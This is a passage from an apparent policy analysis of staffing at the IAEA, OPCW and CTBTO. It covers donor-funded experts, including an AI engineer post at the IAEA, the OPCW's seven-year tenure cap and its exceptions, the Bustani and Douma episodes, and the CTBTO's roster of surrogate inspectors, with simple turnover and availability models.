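- how much time and money it would save;
- whether the benefit would justify the effort;
- how serious the problem was;
- how soon the department needed a solution.

Senior managers approved the result, which lists 17 top priorities for outside support. These priorities include better safeguards for enrichment plants, new ways to verify spent fuel and tools for analysing data with AI.

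This process makes it hard for a donor to invent a project that nobody at the IAEA wants. It has less effect on which of the agency's requests are met, because donors choose which ones to accept. Donors' preferences also affect the requests before they are sent, because agency officials sensibly write them with donors in mind. According to GAO, officials frame requests around their understanding of each country's interests, priorities and resources, and may name the programme or even the American laboratory they would prefer.

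It can be difficult to say whether the agency or a donor started a project. In one case, the agency identified the need, but the technical approach came largely from the donor's laboratories. In 2007 the agency proposed an automatic system for verifying uranium cylinders at enrichment plants. Two American laboratories used US research money to develop analysis methods for it. After seeing their results, the agency formally asked the US support programme in 2013 for a prototype, which it received in February 2022.

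Donors therefore seem to have considerable influence over which tools the agency acquires and when, but the critics offer little evidence that donors influence what it concludes about a state. A list of the requests that no donor had accepted would be a better test of the critics' concern. If those requests mostly concerned problems that mattered little to Washington, Brussels or Tokyo, the critics would have a strong case. The agency could probably produce such a list from its database of requests and donors' responses.

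The dependence is likely to grow. In 2022 voluntary contributions made up about 15 per cent of the cash available for safeguards, and the regular budget supplied the rest, $160.6 million. Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, wrote in January 2026 that improvements to its capabilities increasingly depended on outside support, which he called "not optional".

### An AI engineer for the safeguards department

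The agency uses donors to obtain expertise it lacks, including in AI. In January 2025 it invited 30 outside specialists from universities, research institutes, governments and companies to a three-day workshop in Vienna. Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom paid for several speakers and other costs, and Germany and Russia supplied cost-free experts and junior officers to help, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*.

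Staff were already using AI to sort public information and review camera footage. The workshop's summary concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or analysts, or recommend safeguards conclusions. One of its suggestions for an organisation with strict secrecy rules and limited computing power was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model so that the answer can refer to its sources.

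Three of the 17 priorities in the 2026 list concern AI or automation: tools for advanced analysis, automated methods for handling data, and staff's understanding of AI and other information technology. A later item is to attract recruits from sectors, such as technology, that have had little to do with safeguards. The department said donors could supply expertise through cost-free experts, junior officers and temporary consultants.

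By November 2026 the United States was funding a post for an AI engineer at the IAEA, which had chosen a candidate and was preparing an offer. According to the IAEA's job description, *Artificial Intelligence Engineer*, the engineer will build retrieval systems of the kind the workshop recommended, adapt openly available language models and run them on the agency's own computers. Applicants needed a degree and five years' experience with AI systems. The post is graded P-3, the lowest of the three grades open to type A experts, and the engineer will report to a team leader.

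The department already employs people who do AI engineering, and the new recruit will work with them, so the post adds to an existing skill at least as much as it fills a gap. This is common with cost-free experts. The agency may use them when its staff lack a skill or when the regular budget cannot pay for the work, so a donor-paid post does not always mean that the expertise is rare.

The post also shows how slowly the arrangement can deliver skills in a fast-moving field. The American reference number for the request begins with 25, which suggests that the agency made the request in 2025. If so, at least ten months had passed by November 2026 and nobody had started work, so asking a donor was probably no quicker than ordinary recruitment. The job description lists experience with models "such as GPT-4, BERT, LLaMA, Mistral" as an advantage, and all four families had appeared by the end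 of 2023. A capable engineer can learn newer models, but the list suggests that a written statement of needs goes out of date quickly.

The engineer will probably need to see confidential information from many states to build useful search tools, and would then have to be a type A expert. Some of those states have poor relations with the United States, and they would have to trust the engineer to treat their data as any other international civil servant would, even though Washington can decline to renew the engineer's contract. The agency can make that easier by having its permanent staff review the code and by keeping the system on its own computers. The job description provides for code reviews and an in-house system.

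Short contracts are also a problem because someone has to maintain the system after the engineer leaves. American cost-free experts generally have two-year contracts. They usually write a final report, and the AI engineer's duties include clear documentation. The 2026 priorities also list a need to preserve critical knowledge when staff leave, though it is not among the top 17. Documents can explain how a system works, but a successor may still struggle to learn why its designer rejected the alternatives.

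### What American staff did when they went home

Donors often justify these posts partly by the experience people bring back. In 2015 an office of the US National Nuclear Security Administration asked Brookhaven to find out what happened to Americans who returned from the IAEA. *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization* (Gallucci and Poe, 2015) began with telephone interviews with 11 people: four cost-free experts, three junior professional officers and four salaried staff. Most had settled back easily, and none had looked for work outside safeguards. But several complained that their new employers made little use of what they had learned, and estimated that they spent 80 to 90 per cent of their time on other work.

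The complaints led to an online survey of 35 former staff, of whom 20 replied. Eighteen felt they had returned with valuable skills and expertise. Of the 20, eight spent almost all their time on safeguards, one spent about half, two spent about a day a week, four spent less than a day a week and five spent none.

In Gallucci and Poe's table, nine of the 20 people, or 45 per cent, spent less than a day a week on safeguards. Gallucci and Poe wrote that more than half did, but that is true only if the two people who spent about one day are included. Either way, many were not using their experience much, and 13 of the 20 said that they would love to do more safeguards work.

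Respondents mostly blamed a lack of money. National laboratories had recruited them for their IAEA experience but often had no safeguards projects to pay for their time. A former inspector thought some colleagues saw inspectors as people who "just fill out forms". Another respondent had spent two years applying to laboratories, government offices and think tanks without finding a job that used the experience, and was about to join an unrelated federal agency.

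Only 20 of the 35 people surveyed replied, too few to support precise conclusions. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share spending less than a day a week on safeguards could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. The sample was also not random. Most of the names for the interviews came from the records of the Brookhaven office that recruits for these posts. People with a grievance may have been more willing to reply, or people still in the field may have been easier to find.

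The sample also mixes people with very different careers. Of the 20 respondents, only six had been cost-free experts, six had been junior officers and eight had held salaried jobs. One respondent had served for 20 years. At least three were working for the IAEA again when they answered, which would raise the share doing safeguards work. The study doesn't report results for cost-free experts separately, so it cannot show whether they fared better or worse than directly hired staff.

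Gallucci and Poe asked the interviewees whether they had resigned from their American jobs before leaving, but did not publish a count of the answers. A count would have helped to show how many had jobs to return to, and so how closely their service resembled secondment. The study does show that many went on to work at laboratories that depend on US government money. The Department of Energy funds those laboratories and also chairs the committee that approves funding for the American experts in Vienna. An expert could therefore have reason to please the department, because both the current contract and the next job may depend on it.

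One survey response is a warning for an agency that wants to recruit from technology companies. A product manager who had worked in software said that Silicon Valley employers had at best overlooked their time at the IAEA. They had left the industry, which they called a major risk, hoping for a longer contract that never came. They concluded that without a real prospect of long-term employment, it would have been better not to have worked at the agency.

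## OPCW inspectors: hired directly for seven years

The OPCW, which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, hires its inspectors directly, as the IAEA does, but nearly all OPCW inspectors must leave after seven years. At the IAEA, seven years is a norm that managers can set aside, and in 2011 more than half of its safeguards professionals held long-term appointments. At the OPCW, only the member states can relax the limit. They have done so several times since 2014, always by small amounts, because the OPCW kept losing inspectors it could not easily replace.

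### A "non-career organisation"

Member states call the OPCW a "non-career organisation", which means it grants no permanent contracts. Staff Regulation 4.4, in the consolidated text issued by the OPCW (2017), normally limits a first contract to three years. The Director-General can extend it if the person has performed well and the organisation still needs their particular skills. Staff are not entitled to expect an extension, and each one is supposed to be harder to get than the last. Total service is limited to seven years.

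The Director-General may exempt linguists and locally recruited support staff from the cap. Only the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, can exempt anyone else. The cap therefore covers nearly all professional staff, as Gordon and Ward Neiman noted in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). The two, then the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama, led talks among the members on changing the cap.

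The most senior officials have the least secure contracts. Their first contract lasts three years, and the Director-General can then extend it by one year up to four times, so a director who wants to serve all seven years needs four favourable decisions. Home governments have no formal role in these decisions.

The regulations do permit one financial tie to a government. Staff must normally join the OPCW's provident fund, a retirement savings scheme, but the Director-General may exempt anyone who belongs to a comparable government fund. An inspector hired directly from a ministry could therefore keep building up a government pension at home, much as seconded staff could under the IAEA's 1975 regulations.

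When states introduced the cap, they described it as a way to stop the OPCW from becoming a career organisation, according to CBW Events, a website that follows the chemical and biological weapons treaties. That description does not explain why careers would be a problem. One worry is that permanent officials become entrenched and hard for member states to control. Regular departures also open posts to people from other countries and bring in specialists who have recently worked in chemical plants, laboratories or armed forces. The wish to share posts among nationalities has most clearly influenced later decisions about the cap.

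### What the cap does to turnover and experience

A simple model shows how much a tenure cap reduces staff experience. Suppose a body has a fixed number of posts, everyone serves exactly T years, recruits arrive at an even rate, and a successor fills each empty post at once. Every post then changes hands once every T years, so 1/T of the staff leaves each year. At any moment, the staff's years of service so far are spread evenly from zero to T, so the average is T/2.

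For T = 7, the model gives yearly departures of 1/7, or 14.3 per cent, and average experience of 3.5 years.

| Years each person serves | Departures a year, per 100 posts | Average service so far | People in their first two years, per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 1.5 years | 67 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 3.5 years | 29 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5 years | 20 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 10 years | 10 |

The last column matters because new inspectors need time to learn the job. IAEA officials estimated that theirs took one to two years to become fully capable. If chemical inspectors take as long, 14 to 29 of every 100 are still learning at any time.

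Some people resign early or do not receive an extension, so assuming that everyone serves the full term overstates how long staff stay. If half of all recruits left after three years and the other half after seven, the average stay would be five years, a fifth of the staff would leave each year, and average experience would drop to 2.9 years. For a body of steady size, a strict seven-year cap therefore means that at least 14.3 per cent of staff leave each year and that average experience is at most 3.5 years.

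These figures count only service inside the organisation, so a recruit with ten years in the chemical industry starts at zero in the model. That earlier experience helps an inspector understand a plant, but it teaches little about running an inspection under the treaty or dealing with an uncooperative host government.

### The departures of 2023

Inspectors do not join at an even rate, and because their tenure is capped, those who join together must leave together. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular tenure, 21 of them team leaders, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Most of the 35 must have joined in about 2016.

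The organisation had known their leaving dates for years, but the pandemic kept it from preparing successors. It carried out few inspections from 2020 to 2022, so newer inspectors could not gain the experience needed for promotion. In the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022), the member states predicted a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. Late in 2024 they noted that junior inspectors had still had fewer chances to reach the best level of operational experience.

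The IAEA faced a similar wave when many of its senior inspectors neared retirement together after 2005. Retirement waves come perhaps once in a generation, but under a seven-year cap, the inspectors who replaced those who left in 2023 will be due to leave together in about 2030, unless enough of them leave early or started late to spread out the departures.

### Three exceptions to the cap

Member states have created three exceptions. The oldest lets the Director-General rehire former inspectors. States first allowed this in 2014 and renewed it in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) set conditions that have hardly changed since:

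- the Director-General may rehire former inspectors only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available, including through promotion;
- the person must have had a break in service;
- the new service lasts at most three years and cannot be repeated;
- rehired people may make up no more than 20 per cent of inspectors;
- they must pass on what they know, for example by mentoring colleagues and adding to technical databases.

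States called this an "exceptional and interim measure" in each of the last three renewals, although it has been in place for more than a decade. A shortage that lasts so long probably comes from the cap itself, even if the pandemic made it worse. In 2024 states also began calculating the 20 per cent limit from authorised inspector posts instead of inspectors in service. With 100 authorised posts and 15 vacant, the new wording allows 20 rehired inspectors, up from 17.

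OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, a vacancy notice from the same year, required applicants to have at least six years' experience as OPCW inspectors. They would lead inspections, manage junior inspectors and have coaching duties written into their work plans. The first contract was for two years, with a six-month probation period despite their experience.

The second exception concerns staff still in post. According to an OPCW decision of 2017, the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, had already recognised that year that similar non-career organisations could keep some of their staff for longer. Talks between 2020 and 2022 covered modest changes, and Gordon and Ward Neiman held five more meetings in the autumn of 2023. The great majority of delegations supported small, clear amendments. They came close to agreeing on extensions for serving staff, but some refused to let former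 staff in general return because they feared this would further disadvantage under-represented regions.

The Conference therefore approved only the extensions. Under the decision, published by the OPCW (2023), the Director-General may keep someone for up to three years beyond the usual seven, one year at a time. The case must be exceptional, the work must need continuity, and the person must have an excellent record, including in sharing knowledge. No more than ten positions may be extended at any time.

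Ten extensions make little difference to turnover. If ten of 100 posts ran on ten-year terms and the other 90 on seven-year terms, yearly departures would be 90/7 + 10/10, or 13.9, compared with 14.3 under the plain cap. The decision allows a slightly larger effect, because it limits how many people are in their extra years at once, and a ten-year term includes only three extra years. If ten people were always in their eighth, ninth or tenth year, departures would fall to 12.9. The true effect is smaller, since the ten extensions are shared across a secretariat of several hundred people.

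Extensions can still be valuable if the Director-General chooses well. Keeping the only specialist in a rare type of munition for three more years hardly changes the average, but it gives the organisation time to train a successor.

The Executive Council made the third exception in March 2025. The member states had left the decision to the Council at their Conference the previous November, where they received a paper on wider rehiring at the request of New Zealand and Mexico. The Council's decision, published by the OPCW (2025), lets the Director-General open selected posts to former staff, who compete with other candidates. Those who succeed can serve another seven years, normally after at least three years away. They may return only once and cannot receive a further extension, and returning staff may hold no more than 20 posts at a time.

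Some governments had blocked a similar idea sixteen months earlier. The 2025 text partly addresses their concern by requiring former officials to win an open competition in which the Director-General must consider geography. But people who have spent seven years at the OPCW will have an advantage over applicants from countries that have rarely had staff there.

The next table applies each exception, at its limit, to an imaginary body of 100 inspectors. It assumes that returning inspectors had served exactly seven years and forgotten nothing.

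| Rule | Departures a year | Average OPCW experience |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year cap without exceptions | 14.3 | 3.5 years |
| 20 former inspectors back for three years | 18.1 | 4.5 years |
| Ten people in extra years at any time | 12.9 | 4.0 years |
| 20 former staff back for seven years | 14.3 | 4.9 years |

Rehiring inspectors for three years adds experience but increases turnover, because those posts fall vacant more than twice as often. A second seven-year term adds more experience and leaves turnover unchanged, but it lets an inspector spend fourteen years at the OPCW, close to the career the cap was meant to prevent.

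### Reviews in 2026 and 2027

Member states required a review of each exception. The review of the exception for rehired inspectors was due at the 2026 Conference, which opened in The Hague on 23 November, according to Times of Oman's *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (2026). The Executive Council had recommended the 2022 and 2024 renewals to the Conference in October of those years. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue with entries up to 2 November 2026, lists two decisions from the Council's October 2026 session, on the budget and on an agreement with Ireland. It omits the session's decision number 2, which may or may not have concerned rehiring.

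The timetable for the ten extensions is less clear. States adopted them on 30 November 2023 and asked the Council to evaluate them after three years, then advise the Conference on whether to extend, modify or not renew them. The three years ended a week after the 2026 Conference opened, so if the Council follows the wording strictly, its advice will reach the Conference in 2027, when it must also evaluate the wider rehiring of former staff. States could then consider both exceptions together, which would make more sense than continuing to adjust them separately.

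### Evidence that the OPCW loses knowledge

The Director-General reports to member states every year on the tenure policy. In October 2024 an addendum to one of these reports said the cap made it difficult to plan recruitment and keep the right balance of technical specialities. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) repeated the warning and extended it to the training of inspectors, help for member states and the transfer of knowledge. The Director-General wrote that the policy directly affected succession planning and the organisation's readiness to do its work, but that rehired inspectors had had a "noticeable positive impact", mainly by sharing what they knew.

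This evidence comes from a manager who wanted more freedom over staffing, and it includes no measure of lost knowledge, such as longer inspections or errors that an experienced team would have avoided. According to the same update, the secretariat remained ready for every type of mission throughout the year. The warnings are still credible, because 21 team leaders did leave in one year and member states with no interest in expanding the Director-General's powers have repeatedly accepted the case for exceptions.

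The OPCW is especially likely to lose skills it rarely uses. In a challenge inspection, one member can demand a visit to a site in another at short notice. No state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, and none has requested a formal investigation of alleged use under the convention's own procedure. Several generations of inspectors have therefore trained for these missions and left without carrying one out. The organisation can preserve the skills only through exercises, repeated for each new group.

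Such training takes a lot of work. In the year to mid-2025, 11 new inspectors completed their initial courses. Inspectors who might encounter chemical warfare agents also had to train for that risk, in courses the OPCW ran in Slovakia and Serbia for 10 to 15 people at a time. Others practised setting up a mobile laboratory in the Czech Republic or renewed their certificates in chemical analysis. Because service is capped at seven years and training takes up part of the first contract, the OPCW usually gets less than seven years' use from this training.

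The seven-year limit also hurts long investigations. OPCW teams began working on Syria's chemical weapons in 2013 and were still verifying the destruction of undeclared bombs there in August 2026. An inspector who joined for the first mission would normally have left by 2020. Syrian officials faced no such limit, so for years they could have known the file better than the inspectors questioning them.

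### The case for keeping the cap

Governments that defend the cap have good reasons, the most concrete being access to posts. If 14.3 per cent of posts fall vacant each year, an organisation can correct a regional imbalance within a few years, whereas with twenty-year careers the correction could take a generation. Regional balance matters for verification as well as fairness, because a state is more likely to accept a finding from an inspectorate that includes people from its own region.

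The cap also limits favouritism, because managers cannot reward a compliant inspector with a long career if everyone leaves after seven years. Exceptions restore some of that power, since an official who hopes for one of ten extensions has a reason to please the Director-General. Colleagues who miss out may also suspect that merit played little part in the decision. Reviewers heard a similar complaint about long-term appointments at the IAEA.

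Defenders can add that an organisation should write down what its inspectors know and train their colleagues, so that no inspection depends on one person's memory. Member states have followed this reasoning by attaching demands for better knowledge management to every exception. But some knowledge is hard to write down, such as how to tell whether a plant manager is hiding something or is merely nervous.

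The argument about fresh skills is weaker for chemical weapons than for many other subjects. Recent work in industry improves knowledge of industrial chemistry, but knowledge of old munitions goes out of date slowly. It is also becoming rarer outside the OPCW, because states had finished destroying their declared stockpiles by July 2023 and now employ fewer people who have handled them. For that speciality, the cap removes experienced people who are hard to replace. A body could reasonably set different limits for different specialities, which Regulation 4.4 already permits if the Conference agrees.

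### The removal of José Bustani

A cap on length of service doesn't guarantee that anyone will be allowed to serve that long. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997, and in 2000 the member states unanimously reappointed him for a second term that would run until May 2005. In early 2002 the United States, the largest contributor, sought his removal. It accused him of mismanaging the organisation's finances, damaging staff morale and taking ill-judged initiatives, and argued that he had lost the confidence of members and could no longer lead.

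Bustani rejected the accusations. He said the United States wanted him removed because he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country while Washington was building its case for war. US officials denied that this was the reason. On 22 April 2002 a special session of the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

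Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a court that hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over the decision, but in July 2003 the tribunal ruled that it did and set the dismissal aside. It found the stated reasons too vague. It also reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head only if the states that made the appointment cannot end it at will. It awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

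The tribunal did not decide whether Bustani had managed the OPCW badly or whether Iraq was the motive for his dismissal. It ruled more than a year after the dismissal, when a successor was already in office, and Bustani had not asked for the job back. States that want to remove a Director-General therefore know that they may have to pay compensation, but the amount is small for a large government.

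This was pressure on a direct hire, since no member state employed Bustani or paid him separately. The United States therefore could not simply recall him, as it could have recalled one of its own seconded officials. It had to persuade enough other members to remove him, and it did. The OPCW's inspectors are better protected, since they answer to the Director-General and the Conference does not vote on them. But their extensions depend on a Director-General who now knows that powerful members can end a term early.

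### The dispute over the Douma report

The second episode involved inspectors themselves. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. An OPCW fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Syria and its ally Russia maintained that rebels had staged the scene.

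Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked. Its author, the inspector Ian Henderson, thought the two gas cylinders at the site were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In November 2019 WikiLeaks published an internal email from June 2018 in which a second inspector complained that a draft of the mission's interim report misrepresented the evidence. The two men's supporters, who came to include Bustani, said that managers had suppressed the views of people who had worked on the case in Syria.

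The Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. In February 2020 it reported that both former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias also said that neither had known all the evidence. He said Henderson had only assisted the mission and had written the assessment without access to everything it had gathered, while the second inspector had left the OPCW before the mission did most of its analysis. Henderson disputed this description of his role.

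The inquiry was about confidentiality, so it could not show who was right about the cylinders. A separate OPCW team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped them, killing 43 people. Its investigation weighs heavily against Henderson's assessment. But Russia rejected the finding, and people who distrusted the OPCW's management were unlikely to be persuaded by another OPCW team.

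The employment history in the 2020 inquiry connects the affair to the seven-year cap. Henderson worked at the OPCW from 1997 to 2005 and returned in 2016. The second inspector worked there from 1998 to 2011 and returned in 2015. Both stayed longer than seven years the first time, probably because states phased in the cap. Both came back after states first allowed rehiring in 2014, and each left again about three years later.

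Both men therefore knew the organisation well and could expect no further career in it. That may have freed them to object when others kept quiet, and an inspectorate needs such objections to catch its own mistakes. It may also have weakened their reasons to keep a disagreement internal. Two people are too few to show which effect is stronger, and long-serving officials elsewhere have leaked documents too. The OPCW's power over them was limited because it cannot dismiss inspectors who have already left or refuse them an extension, although their duty of confidentiality continues.

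## CTBTO: time-limited staff and a roster of inspectors from member states

The CTBTO limits its staff to seven years of service, as the OPCW does, but it has no standing team of inspectors. It trains seismologists, radiation specialists and other experts who keep their jobs at home, and it would call them up if a state requested an inspection. The CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*, a 2016 call for candidates, contrasts this roster with the standing inspectorates of the IAEA and the OPCW. The roster costs little and draws on people who practise their specialities every day. But no state can request an inspection yet, so the CTBTO has tried the roster only in exercises.

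### Preparing for inspections that no state can request

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and will take effect 180 days after all 44 states named in it have ratified it. Those states took part in the 1996 disarmament talks and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, according to Mayhew and Höfter in *Navigating the CTBTO*. By October 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not, according to the Namib Times article *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026).

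Until they do, the Preparatory Commission, made up of all the signatories, promotes ratification and prepares the verification system. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the network already sends data to Vienna. The secretariat therefore has daily work for engineers and data analysts, but none for inspectors outside training and exercises.

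### Three-year contracts and a seven-year limit

According to the CTBTO's recruitment page, about 300 people from more than 90 countries work in its secretariat. The *Staff Regulations and Rules for the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023) allow only fixed-term contracts, normally of up to three years each. The Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat, may renew them but must bear in mind the Commission's "non-career nature", and staff have no right to expect renewal. The Executive Secretary appoints most staff alone but makes recommendations to the Commission for the most senior posts, which gives member states a say in who runs the technical divisions.

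The article on appointments sets no limit on total service. The seven-year maximum appears in a CTBTO vacancy notice for a human resources post, which describes it as a policy that supports "staff rotation and knowledge transfer". But the OPCW's Director-General has told member states that a seven-year cap makes it harder to pass knowledge on. Both could be right, since a planned departure helps knowledge transfer only if the successor arrives in time to learn from the person leaving.

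*国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a Japanese study of staff tenure and job security, treats the two organisations as rare examples of bodies that limit how long staff can serve in order to avoid a bloated and rigid bureaucracy.

Despite the cap, the CTBTO can evidently replace the people who leave. Its vacancy rate fell to 5 per cent in 2025, when the IAEA's was 15 per cent, though a vacancy rate does not measure how much the new staff know.

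Under the staff rules, the Executive Secretary may not let staff members accept pay, gifts or honours from a government, with a few small exceptions such as academic awards. States can still donate cost-free experts and junior professional officers, according to the recruitment page, but the regulations have no separate rule for them. A donor could presumably pay the Commission, which would then pay the expert, as happens under the IAEA's type A contracts. The staff rules apply to consultants and project personnel only as far as their contracts provide, so the duties of a donated expert hired in either role would depend on the contract.

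### How a national expert would become an inspector

The treaty's Protocol, in the text published by CTBTO (2023), sets out how states and the Director-General, who will head the secretariat once the treaty is in force, would create the list of inspectors:

1. Each state sends the Director-General the names, qualifications and experience of its candidates within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it.
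2. The secretariat sends all states the combined list within 60 days of the treaty taking effect.
3. Each state acknowledges the list and then has 30 days to refuse anyone on it in writing. If a state does not reply in time, it has accepted everyone. A refusal keeps the person out of that state's territory but not out of inspections elsewhere.

The list of inspectors would therefore be complete about three months after the treaty took effect. Until then nobody can formally be an inspector, so the CTBTO calls the people it trains "surrogate inspectors".

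Later objections take effect only after 30 days and cannot remove anyone from a team already named for an inspection. A government therefore could not carry out a secret test and then remove the best radiation specialists from the team, whereas Iran excluded experienced IAEA inspectors while inspections were under way. It could still object to those specialists months before a planned test. If refusals left too few inspectors, the Director-General would refer the matter to the Executive Council of 51 member states, but the provision on refusals sets no penalty.

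### Who would command the team

The Director-General would decide the team's size and members, and would be responsible for their actions. The Protocol gives the home employer no part in this. During an inspection, the members would have immunities like those of diplomats, and only the Director-General could waive their immunity from legal proceedings.

The ban on inspectors from the requesting and inspected states does not cover nationals of their allies. If the United States requested an inspection in Russia, for example, the Protocol would exclude Americans and Russians but allow British and Belarusian inspectors, unless Russia had already refused them by name. The requesting state may propose one of the listed inspectors as its observer, who has most of the inspection team's immunities but is not a member of the team.

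### Fifteen weeks of training in three and a half years

The Commission began to develop its training programme in 1997 and has completed three training cycles, the third of which began in October 2016. Under CTBTO's *Information and guidance for candidates for the 3rd OSI training cycle*, a state's diplomatic mission had to nominate each candidate in a formal note and confirm its support in writing. Candidates also had to commit to being available for the whole cycle. The Commission then chose among them by expertise, health, region, gender balance and command of English.

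The third cycle had 18 weeks of courses over about three and a half years, and each person attended at most 15 of them. Trainees first learned the treaty's rules, safety and basic search methods. They then specialised in areas such as seismic techniques or radioactive gases, and finished with a leadership course and two weeks in the field. The Commission paid for travel and accommodation. The guidance mentions no salary, so home employers presumably went on paying their staff. Employers gave up about 8 per cent of each trainee's time, which a large national laboratory can absorb more easily than a small geological survey.

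The roster now has about 170 people, according to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*. They stay on it as long as they refresh their skills and remain physically fit, and the nominating state does not change their designation.

That total may overstate how many would come. The roster already had 100 people when the third cycle began, according to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Introductory Course kicks off third training cycle*. CTBTO's *Intensive ‘hands-on’ Training for the On-Site Inspection Third Training Cycle Participants* reports 72 candidates from 47 states at one of its courses. If all 72 qualified and nobody left, the total would be 172, so hardly anyone can have left the roster during the cycle, which ended in 2021. Either retention was unusually high or the list includes people who have retired, changed jobs or lost interest.

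In 2023 the CTBTO moved to a continuous training programme, which lets new people join partway through instead of waiting years for the next cycle. That November it brought together 77 trainees from 37 states, according to CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme*. They practised first aid and radiation monitoring, and negotiated with a course leader who played the inspected state's representative. The organisers also recorded presentations as refresher training for the existing roster, though recordings give inspectors no practice in negotiating with a reluctant host.

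### Exercises in Jordan, Hungary and Namibia

The CTBTO held its first large field exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and its second near the Dead Sea in Jordan in November and December 2014. The Jordan exercise lasted five weeks and involved more than 200 people, including dozens of inspectors, evaluators and other observers, according to EARTH Magazine's *On-site inspections*.

In its 2014 exercise in Jordan, the CTBTO depended on member states for help with inspection techniques as well as for inspectors. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, by Summers and Bramnik of the secretariat's inspection division, lists 17 techniques and how far each exercise tested them. Six relied on support from member states in 2014, including the measurement of gamma radiation and of two radioactive gases that can reveal an underground explosion. The support may have included operators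 as well as instruments. A state that lends both can weaken an inspection by withholding either, so an organisation that borrows its inspectors has good reason to own its equipment. Summers and Bramnik expected 14 of the techniques to be fully available for the 2026 exercise. The secretariat was still developing field measurement of one of the gases, argon-37, and had only a concept for drilling.

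A smaller exercise in Hungary in June 2024 brought together more than 130 participants from 42 countries, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. Forty surrogate inspectors formed the inspection team, the most that the Protocol normally allows on the ground at once. The CTBTO can therefore assemble a full team from the roster when it sets the date itself.

The third large exercise was planned for Sri Lanka in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, but it took place in Namibia in 2026. It ran from 10 October to 20 November with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). By mid-October, teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites, Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in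 Erongo*. The organisers used an invented scenario and artificial data, with no explosives or nuclear material.

Secretariat staff were to make up 32 per cent of the participants, or about 80 people, more than a quarter of the secretariat. Some of them would have run the exercise and played other roles in it, work that a real inspection would not require. Still, the roster needs a sizeable permanent staff to train, equip and support it.

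Under a strict seven-year cap, nobody on the secretariat's staff during the 2014 exercise in Jordan could have served continuously until the 2026 exercise in Namibia. Surrogate inspectors have no such limit, so someone trained in the first cycle could have taken part in both. The CTBTO may therefore depend more on people who work elsewhere than on its own staff for practical knowledge of how a large inspection runs.

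The exercises provide little evidence of whether inspectors would come at short notice. *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), a conference poster, argues that an exercise is inevitably artificial, partly because its organisers can choose the location. They can also choose the date. CTBTO (2025) announced the dates of the Namibia exercise more than ten months ahead, so employers had ample time to arrange cover. It would be useful to know how many invited inspectors still could not get leave.

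### What home jobs keep fresh, and what they save

For skills such as seismology, a roster has a clear advantage over a standing inspectorate, which would have no inspections to carry out. A seismologist who studies earthquakes all year uses current instruments and software and meets other specialists, whereas a full-time test-ban inspector would spend that time in training.

But an inspector also has to negotiate access to a building, protect samples so that nobody can later claim tampering, and work within the treaty's limits on what the team may see. Few inspectors' regular jobs involve any of this. Surrogate inspectors practise it on courses and in exercises, but the team in Hungary had only 40 places, enough for less than a quarter of the roster.

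The roster saves the CTBTO a lot of money, because employing all 170 surrogate inspectors full time would increase its staff by more than half. Member states would probably not pay for that. They have traditionally let the budget rise only with inflation, according to Mayhew and Höfter, and they froze it for 2026 and 2027 without adjusting for inflation. However, the roster shifts some of the cost to the inspectors' home employers, who pay them between call-ups and release them for training.

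### Whether employers would release people in time

Each day spent assembling the team shortens the search, because the 60 days allowed for an inspection start when the request is approved. The evidence also fades as aftershocks die away and xenon-133, one of the gases inspectors look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days.

A roster of 170 may not be enough to fill a team of 40, because the team needs particular skills. Suppose an inspection requires four people in each of ten specialities, the roster has 17 in each, and each person is available with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number available in each speciality then follows a binomial distribution with 17 trials. The chance of filling all ten specialities is the chance that at least four people are available in any given speciality, raised to the tenth power.

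| Chance that each person can come (p) | Average number available | Chance of filling all ten specialities |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 85 | 94% |
| 2/5 | 68 | 62% |
| 1/3 | 57 | 25% |
| 1/4 | 43 | 1% |

If a third of the roster could come, the CTBTO would have 57 people for 40 places and would probably still lack someone it needed. The model overstates this risk in two ways. Some people have more than one speciality, and the limit of 40 applies to the number of people present at one time, so specialists needed later could arrive later.

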